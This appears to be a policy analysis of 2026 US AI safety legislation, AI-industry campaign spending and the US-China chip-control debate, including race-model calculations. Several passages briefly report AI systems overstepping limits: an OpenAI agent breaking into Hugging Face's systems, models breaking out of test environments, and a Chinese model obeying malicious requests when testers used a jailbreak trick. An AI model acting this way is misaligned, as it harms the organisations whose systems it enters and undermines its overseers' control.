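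The July bill still stalled. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that many Democrats considered its preemption unacceptable and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. In November she released a revision that set a federal minimum and let states go further. Within two weeks, two stronger bills were competing with hers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three and found that none would override stronger state laws, which it called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

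The table sets these bills beside the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September.

| Bill | Main requirements | Overrides stronger state laws? | Backing | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers; power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | No | Trahan; Encode praised the July version, with reservations | Revised in November; July version in House committee |
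| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release; independent verifiers | No | Senator Adam Schiff | Newly announced, 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; developer liability; possible limits on the pace of development | No | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and on systems with "precursor" traits; pause in advanced development | Unclear | Sanders and Casar | Not passed |

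Safety groups had only days to respond to the texts of the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, so the bills' backers are mostly their sponsors. The labs' position on federal legislation in general is clearer than their position on particular bills. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for federal legislation by mid-September.

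Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim feared that it would close off stronger legislation. This is the session's clearest case of the inside-lab strategy hindering other safety work, because a company's reputation for caution could have made a weak bill look sufficient. There is little sign of this harm in what followed, however. Within seven weeks Congress had three proposals that were all stronger than Anthropic's on state law, and at least two that were stronger on federal powers.

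### Whether holding out was right

Judging by later proposals, the groups that refused the June bargain have done well. Trahan and Obernolte had offered audits in exchange for three years without state laws on AI development. By December, members of Congress were proposing government approval of new models, with no limits on state laws.

The refusal also kept open the option of state limits on AI development, which soon became valuable. In November a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, and order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the states the best hope for fast action and reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would work on the recommendations from January. A cap on self-improvement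 regulates development almost by definition, so the June draft would very probably have blocked it until 2029. Bullock had warned about exactly this kind of law. Leicht was less hopeful about the states in an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, which considered state legislation unlikely to affect how the most powerful AI turned out and not worth the political baggage.

But a better bill may be harder to pass. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. By December, Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not signed on to her revision, and the SAFE AI Act, with one Republican sponsor, was the only bipartisan bill of the three. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of heavy AI regulation, wrote in October that there would be no national framework unless Democrats took preemption seriously. Even after winning both houses, Democrats need Republican votes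 to reach the 60 usually required in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of them had reached the House floor.

Timing also matters, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If superintelligence could arrive in 2027, a modest auditing law passed in the summer of 2026 might have been worth more than a strict one that starts in 2028. However, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so part of what the June draft offered may happen without Congress acting. But Bullock warned that the executive branch was making up its rules case by case. A president can also withdraw an instruction much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

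### Campaign money and the November elections

Safety groups can also improve their bargaining position by convincing politicians that they will lose votes if they oppose regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson, the president of ARI, helped to found its network. This means Anthropic funded political allies of ARI, the group that fought hardest against preemption. Anthropic later circulated a bill that included preemption.

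Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, was on the other side. Both networks spent heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future wanted to stop Alex Bores, a state legislator who had championed AI safety, and the other network wanted to elect him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht mentions $19 million spent on Bores's behalf and says nobody has a convincing account of what effect the money had. He thinks other politicians learned from the fight to stay away from AI, and that congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position on it.

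By October the industry's advantage had shrunk. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised nothing in the previous quarter, while political action committees (PACs) that favoured safety had become a major source of campaign money. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

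These results show that candidates could support AI regulation and still win despite a large industry fund, but not that safety money won seats. Transformer's analysis found little sign that AI as an issue decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a group that backed many of them would have had a good record even if its advertisements had persuaded nobody. Campaign groups also prefer to back likely winners. Close primaries would be a better test because the candidates belong to the same party, and the best-known close primary went badly for the safety side.

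Politicians may react to the apparent lesson, whatever actually caused the result. A senator who believes that Leading the Future failed sees less risk in voting for a licensing bill, so Anthropic's donation may have helped groups that want much stricter rules than Anthropic does.

### Whether a ban makes licensing look moderate

If the contrast effect works in Congress, a senator who wants to require licences for companies should seem reasonable next to one who wants to outlaw superintelligence. The order of events fits this, since Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban in early September, Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that it was radical but gaining traction, and the licensing bill followed in December.

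Licensing had become respectable before September, though, largely because of the Trump administration. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack. Bullock describes how senior officials then began to consider requiring new models to be approved, as medicines are. On 12 June the administration used export-control powers to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's bill would in effect put the administration's existing approach into law. Schiff therefore hardly needed Sanders to make the bill look moderate, since a Republican administration was already doing what it proposed.

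Other events also made stricter bills more likely, and would probably have produced them even if nobody had proposed a ban. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of both parties introduced new bills that week, including one that would require a way to shut down dangerous AI. In a September poll, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

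The ban may have had more influence on one provision of the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow CAISI to forbid fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had addressed this directly. By then, Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, and other members were making similar demands. A moderate bill now included part of what the radicals wanted, which matters more to halt advocates than whether Schiff looks reasonable.

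Even here, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act may have been responding to new evidence about AI rather than to Sanders's bill. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up came out in November, and OpenAI published similar evidence shortly before the Act's outline appeared. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors cite expert warnings and models that broke out of test environments. They do not mention Sanders's bill, though politicians seldom credit a more radical colleague. The experiments on protest groups also give little reason to expect a large effect from his bill, since radical aims on their own did not reliably help moderates.

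### Whether a ban divides the coalition or hands opponents a target

Opponents found the ban easy to attack. In November the libertarian magazine Reason ran a headline saying that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill is open to that objection because its list of "precursor" traits is broad enough that it may cover products already on sale. If a legislator supports a mild audit requirement, opponents could then link it to a bill that would shut companies down.

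However, they did not need the ban to make such attacks. In mid-September President Trump denounced what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He was responding to company leaders who wanted to slow development and pass federal legislation, a much milder request than Sanders's. Leading the Future had spent heavily against Bores months before the ban existed. If moderate proposals attract the same accusations, withdrawing the radical one would protect moderates less than they might hope.

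The evidence for a split is weaker still. Safety groups fell out publicly over preemption in June, three months before Sanders and Casar's announcement. Beyer and Jacobs objected to the July FRONTIER Act for the same reason, and Obernolte's absence from the revised version probably has more to do with state law than with superintelligence. Maloy, a Republican, put her name to the SAFE AI Act two months after the ban appeared, and in a statement she praised the act for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards.

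A split could still come when Democrats choose a bill to put to a vote. Halt advocates would then have to decide whether to support a licensing law that lets companies keep building more powerful models. If they opposed it as a distraction, it could lose a few votes that it badly needed. ARI's campaign against Trahan shows that safety groups will attack a partial measure when they think a better one is coming. They can also soften their position when the text changes, as Encode did in July.

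### Ngo's warning about seeking power

Opponents may also object more to the influence safety advocates are gathering than to what they want. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek jobs in government and try to steer the leading companies. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone wants power for good reasons, so societies have developed defences, including suspicion, hostile publicity and rival coalitions, against anyone who gathers it. Ngo expected these conflicts to intensify as AI became more important.

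He suggested putting more weight on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and designing ways to keep any group from gaining too much control. He also suggested caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already agree about AI risk, since competent people will take the danger seriously as it becomes more obvious.

If Ngo is right, one group's bid for influence can hurt others that had no part in it. Leicht gives an example from before the 2026 session. He thought many advocates' public positions on SB 1047, a California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, were enough to discredit them with politicians on the other side. He sees the same danger in campaign spending. When the money comes from a few closely connected groups, opponents can easily describe them as a single faction and raise money against it.

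The backlash against Anthropic in November closely fits Ngo's description. The *MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker; Beff Jezos, the online persona of a leading advocate of faster AI development; and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a worldwide halt. But Soares's signature also counts against the broadest version of the argument, because critics could distinguish Anthropic from the rest of the safety community well enough for one of that community's best-known figures to join them.

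One reply to Ngo is that every serious political movement seeks power. Environmentalists raise money and place allies in government, and people who refuse to do this leave decisions to those with fewer scruples. Leading the Future, the industry's fund, started with at least five times what Anthropic gave to Public First Action. If safety groups had stayed out of the elections for fear of looking ambitious, the fund would have faced little organised opposition. The fund's troubles suggest the defences Ngo describes also work against the industry.

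Another reply is that the backlash may be worth it, since Trahan narrowed her bill even though ARI's campaign made enemies. But Ngo was concerned about what happens over many years, and a single session is too short to test that. Politicians who felt bullied in 2026 may retaliate when a later bill comes up.

Leicht and Ngo would also treat the problem differently. Leicht wants many separate groups to spend safety money, so that each can speak to a different part of the political spectrum and opponents have no single target. Washington has few AI safety groups, and it lost one when the Center for AI Policy closed for lack of funds. But if the same few hundred lab employees paid for all the new groups, a suspicious outsider might think the variety was meant to hide their common funding. More organisations would answer Ngo's objection only if they were really independent of their donors, which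 includes being free to campaign against the companies that had made those donors rich.

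## Anthropic's argument that a US lead makes agreement with China easier

A law passed by Congress cannot stop a company in Beijing from training a dangerous model, and opponents of American AI rules have used that fact for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website, funded by Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic instead wants the United States to get so far ahead that it can be careful without falling behind, and can persuade China to be careful too. If that is right, the democratic-lead strategy makes a treaty more likely, and people who support both the strategy and a treaty are hedging sensibly. But the export controls that protect the lead might also convince China that there is nothing to negotiate about.

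### From chips to diplomacy in four steps

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) came out on 14 May, while President Trump was in Beijing for a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Congress was debating chip controls at the time, as The Decoder noted. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and are spreading around the world on cheap hardware.

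Anthropic's argument starts from the view that computing power decides who leads in AI. Talent, data and algorithms matter too, but a lab without enough chips can do little with them, and a lab with more chips can run more experiments to find better algorithms. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese company Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites projects that America will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

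Yet Anthropic also put the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. If chips determine the size of the lead, a country with so few should be further behind. Anthropic explains that Chinese labs get round the controls by smuggling chips, renting data centres in Southeast Asia, and using thousands of fake accounts to train their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation). American prosecutors, for example, have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The rest of the argument now depends on whether governments can close these routes, which they had not done by May 2026.

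If they can, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. With that lead, an American model launched in 2028 would have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic asks for stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, penalties for distillation, and help in selling American AI abroad.

Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would rush out new models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In support, it points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that one model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs are less careful,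 but they don't show that the close race is the reason, or that American labs would slow down if China fell further behind.

Anthropic spends only a few sentences on the last step of its argument, from a lead to an agreement. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and asserts that the prospects are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In its optimistic scenario, the lead gives the US leverage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

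### Negotiating from strength

Others have supplied the missing reasoning. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. According to a summary of his view by the news site Domino Theory, the United States should combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls that widen its lead as far as possible. It could then work out the rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them.

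Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced the talks, told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as America was. His remark supports Anthropic's argument less than it seems to. Bessent was comparing an American lead with a Chinese one, so his remark does not show whether a 24-month lead is better than a six-month one. The talks he described were about keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, which both governments want regardless of who is ahead. He also did not say how much export controls contribute to the lead, and the administration had approved limited sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China in January.

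In McGuire's proposal, "agreement" means that America writes the rules and China accepts them. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* went further. In Transformer's summary, a coalition of allied countries would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips, then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a coalition with superior AI-equipped armed forces. A treaty that slows dangerous development is a different kind of agreement, because it would have to bind the leader too. A growing lead could therefore make China more willing to sign such a treaty and America less willing.

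In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different reason for wanting a lead. He argued that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its advantage by pausing to work on alignment, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes a great deal. Like Barnett and Scher, they doubt that China would do nothing in response. Even if it did nothing, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the regime without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration that has proclaimed global AI dominance as its aim.

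Anthropic's optimistic scenario has a similar gap. Anthropic writes that the American lead gives democracies breathing room to set rules, but the scenario does not include an American slowdown. The lead is still growing in 2028, whereas it would normally shrink if the US were using it to proceed more cautiously. Amodei called for a slowdown four months after Anthropic published the scenario.

### What Ding and Triolo think is missing

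In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, lists seven of Anthropic's assumptions that he considers unfounded. Several concern timing. He notes that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that the date has now moved to 2028. He also doubts Anthropic's suggestion that new AI abilities would change the military balance within weeks. In his research on more than ten earlier technologies of similar breadth, adoption was slow. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

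This matters for a treaty because export controls slow China now, but any homegrown chip industry they encourage would matter more later. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the controls' drawbacks far outweigh their benefits. A reader objected that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI improving enormously in a short time. The acceleration that METR and OpenAI recorded in 2026 strengthens that objection, though it concerns how fast models improve, not how fast armies adopt them.

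Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He argues that if Anthropic sincerely wants to work with China on safety, it should admit that tighter chip controls will undermine that work, especially if governments later want to use the chips to check compliance. He accepts that the controls might be worthwhile despite this.

In a passage that Domino Theory quotes, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic never explains why deeper cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial". He expects a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition to make technical talks harder.

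Anthropic could answer that enemies sometimes cooperate on safety. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues mention, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries also agreed to limit their strategic weapons, but they signed the first limits in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. In 1946, when America had a nuclear monopoly, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. These two negotiations prove little about AI, but neither supports the claim that the best time to negotiate is when one side has a large lead.

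Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the same think tank as McGuire, thinks by contrast that Washington should consider relaxing the controls in return for a safety pact. He calls them an act of aggression that failed to stop China from building powerful AI. A restriction gives China a reason to sign only if signing would ease it. If the United States intends to keep widening its lead whatever China does, the controls may still slow Chinese labs, but it can't use them to bargain.

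### A model of the race

Ding argues against Anthropic by citing *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which gives a mathematical version of the idea that a close race is dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

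A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, America and China, each know the other's capability. America is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety s. To win, China must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from racing is just under s − Δ. If it lets America finish first, it can expect s(1 − e). China has no reason to race as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. America can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e, without giving China a reason to race.

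When American capability is 1.5, Chinese capability is 1.3 and enmity is 0.8, America's lead is 0.2. The highest safety level America can then choose without giving China a reason to overtake it is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If America chose 0.5 instead, China could win with a safety level just under 0.3. China's expected payoff would then also be just under 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it let America win.

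| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

For a given level of enmity, a large lead is much safer than a small one, as Anthropic argues. Ding's citation does not show otherwise, because the sentence he quotes is about adding more teams when each knows only its own capability, not the size of the lead.

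But enmity matters as much as the lead, because safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity until safety reaches its maximum. A policy that widens the lead by half makes the race safer only if it raises enmity by less than half. In the table, going from a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.4 to a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.8 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 62.5%. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this calculation, because the leader just has to worry about whether the follower will race. How careful America can be therefore depends partly on how much China dreads an American victory. In the model's terms, Triolo's complaint is that Anthropic's policies and tone raise enmity.

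Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that giving the teams information can make disaster more likely, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 37.5% chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is about 63% when each team knows only its own capability, and 59% when both teams know both.

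Real people in a similar game behaved partly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe option that moved them forward one step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Across 338 participants, those who were ahead tended to play more safely, and those who fell behind took more risks. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors they included. The more reliable finding was that people played unsafely right after their opponent did. If governments behave the same way, an American lead may make American labs more cautious and Chinese labs more reckless, and what each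 side sees the other doing may matter more than the gap between them.

### Why a safer race is not yet a treaty

The 2013 model supports Anthropic's claim about close races but not its claim about talks, because teams in the model cannot make agreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. When the states are nearly level and neither fears losing control of AI enough to pause, both race because each fears the other will win. A lead can change this, but it does not necessarily get both states to pause, as a treaty would require. In one of the paper's four outcomes, the leader feels secure enough to pause, but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. For both to pause, the laggard must also think that uncontrolled AI would be worse than losing. Export controls don't persuade it of that, but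 shared safety research or a frightening accident might.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the best theoretical support for Anthropic's position. Gan models a pause that either country might secretly break. In the main example, China is six months behind with much less research capacity. It would need 12 months of cheating to overtake a paused America, which leaves time to catch it. With the same lag but as much capacity as America, China would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the example's monitoring cost the agreement could not begin. Measures like those Anthropic wants would give America more time to detect cheating. For instance, halving the rate at which know-how leaks to China would extend the 12 months to 14.9.

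However, a lead can also make a deal less attractive to the country that is behind. The main example assumes that each side would get an equal share of control if the agreement collapsed into a race, and on that assumption the pause is sustainable for almost 19 months. If the leader could expect 55% of control, that drops to about 11 months, and at 60% to three, because the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out. Gan chose the payoffs, so these figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. But they suggest that the ideal lead for a treaty would make cheating slow without making the leader likely to win, and export controls cannot easily slow cheating without also improving the leader's chances.

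In a race without an agreement, ignorance of a rival's progress can be safer. But in Gan's model, once two sides have promised to go slowly, each needs to see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that the longer a company can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

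### The lead and the language used to sell it

A government can restrict chip sales without announcing a struggle for world domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) similarly distinguishes keeping a general technological advantage over China, which most American politicians want, from racing to superintelligence. In the terms of the 2013 model, chip controls are meant to increase the US lead, but speeches promoting them may increase enmity.

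Anthropic is partly aware of this. In its paper, it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expresses respect for the Chinese people and China's AI researchers. But it also describes the contest as largely "a race for compute" and writes of "AI dominance". It ranks the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome, though a treaty would need the agreement of that party's officials.

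Researchers worried about such language well before ChatGPT. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. It also looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. Rendall and colleagues quote the conclusion of Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 follow-up, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A longer passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that many of those actors profit from the story, and that the real race to human-level AI is mostly between American companies.

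Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, reports that China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. It also reports that the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a state-led push for superintelligence would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build general intelligence, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

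There is also some evidence that American rhetoric makes a treaty harder to reach. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released an AI plan whose opening line declared a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's testimony, but weakening the people in Beijing who would argue for a treaty is the most plausible way for American rhetoric to hurt one. Accusations of theft may have a similar effect. Six days after Anthropic's paper, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called distillation a widely accepted industry technique and put the American charges in sceptical quotation marks. The article shows irritation within a Chinese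 university, but it doesn't show that the government would refuse to negotiate.

Talk of a race with China does not reliably lead to the policy Anthropic wants. The Trump administration kept the Biden administration's rhetoric but used it to justify nearly the opposite policy on chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. He also used China's progress to defend the repeal of Biden's AI order. A lab that stresses the Chinese threat to get export controls may therefore help others argue for more chip sales and fewer safety rules.

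The usual reply is that competition exists whatever anyone calls it. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite this as the standard example of why America should not stop alone. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric of 2018 "reflects real shifts in strategy". American planners also have to consider what Chinese labs could do in three years, not only current official documents.

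This reply shows that the rivalry is real, but not that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap is a company's plan, and wanting to lead in AI is a much broader aim. Even if the competition is real, the choice of words still matters. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays argue that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China may feel forced to race if the framing becomes widely accepted. Anthropic could stop talking about dominance and still ask for all the same export controls, though it might find fewer allies in Washington.

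### What would count as evidence

A US-China treaty signed while America was far ahead would not by itself prove that the lead had made agreement easier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated the American lead and also frightened people in China. A Chinese analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China to an army still sharpening its swords while its opponent had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The next month, Trump and Xi's governments agreed to talk about AI. China may have agreed because it was behind, or both governments may have agreed because they saw the danger. If it was the danger, a similar model from a Chinese lab might have had the same effect.

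Better evidence would come from whether each side changes its terms as the gap widens or narrows. If the lead helps, China should accept inspections or limits that it refused when the gap was smaller, and its officials should privately cite their weakness as a reason. China should also become less willing to make concessions when America relaxes the controls. If it makes more concessions instead, Mallaby's approach looks better than McGuire's. The chip sales approved in January 2026 are a poor first test because Mythos appeared before the talks began.

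The US lead would be hurting the chances of a treaty if China broke off talks after new export controls, made their removal a condition of any deal, or moved its labs onto Chinese chips that foreign inspectors could not monitor. Another sign would be Chinese advocates of safety losing influence after American announcements. To separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the rhetoric around it, researchers could compare controls that Washington introduced quietly with similar ones that it presented as a blow against China.

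American behaviour matters equally to the test. If US officials used a growing lead to delay risky models, share safety methods or offer limits on American labs, the lead would be working as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hoped. If they instead cited it as a reason to sign nothing, the democratic-lead strategy would have blocked the treaty strategy in Washington, whatever China was willing to accept.

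## Chip controls and the US-China talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips throughout. Comparing the talks with the restrictions gives a rough test of whether the democratic-lead strategy interferes with the treaty strategy. In 2026 China kept meeting American officials after new chip rules came out, but it also refused American chips it could have bought, which may make a future treaty harder to verify.

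### Geneva and the two years after it

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the restrictions with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. President Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco that month, and Fudan University traces the start of official dialogue on AI to that meeting. So the tightening did not prevent the two governments from agreeing to talk.

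The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. He judges that the meeting produced no meaningful progress because each side had expected a different conversation. This is the clearest case of chip controls getting in the way of safety talks, but the account comes from an American analyst. A Chinese delegate might say that the Americans had refused to discuss the subject China cared about most.

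Later in 2024 Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says this took a year of difficult diplomacy. The agreement probably required neither side to give anything up, since no government had said it wanted AI to make that decision. In December the Biden administration tightened chip controls again.

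The official AI dialogue then lapsed for two years. The December rule may have contributed, as may a new American president and a trade war. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but nothing followed, according to CNAS. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that, as part of the trade deal from that trip, the United States postponed for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. Washington was therefore already willing to bargain over export controls, but for commercial peace rather than AI safety.

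### The H200 sales and the Beijing summit

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the controls on selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one tier below the company's best. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse licences for these sales, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. Sellers had to certify that American customers would not go short, that the buyer had adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The conditions did not require Chinese buyers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities or make any other AI safety commitments.

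China then largely declined the offer. Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. By July, an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Trump and Xi did not sign an AI safety pact when they met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, although some news aggregators have since reported that they did. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 17 May, lists aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but has no item on AI. Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said only that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026).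 Stan, writing for The Next Web, also reports that nothing was signed, which matches both governments' statements. The mistake may have come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC during the summit that the two countries planned to set up a protocol on best practices.

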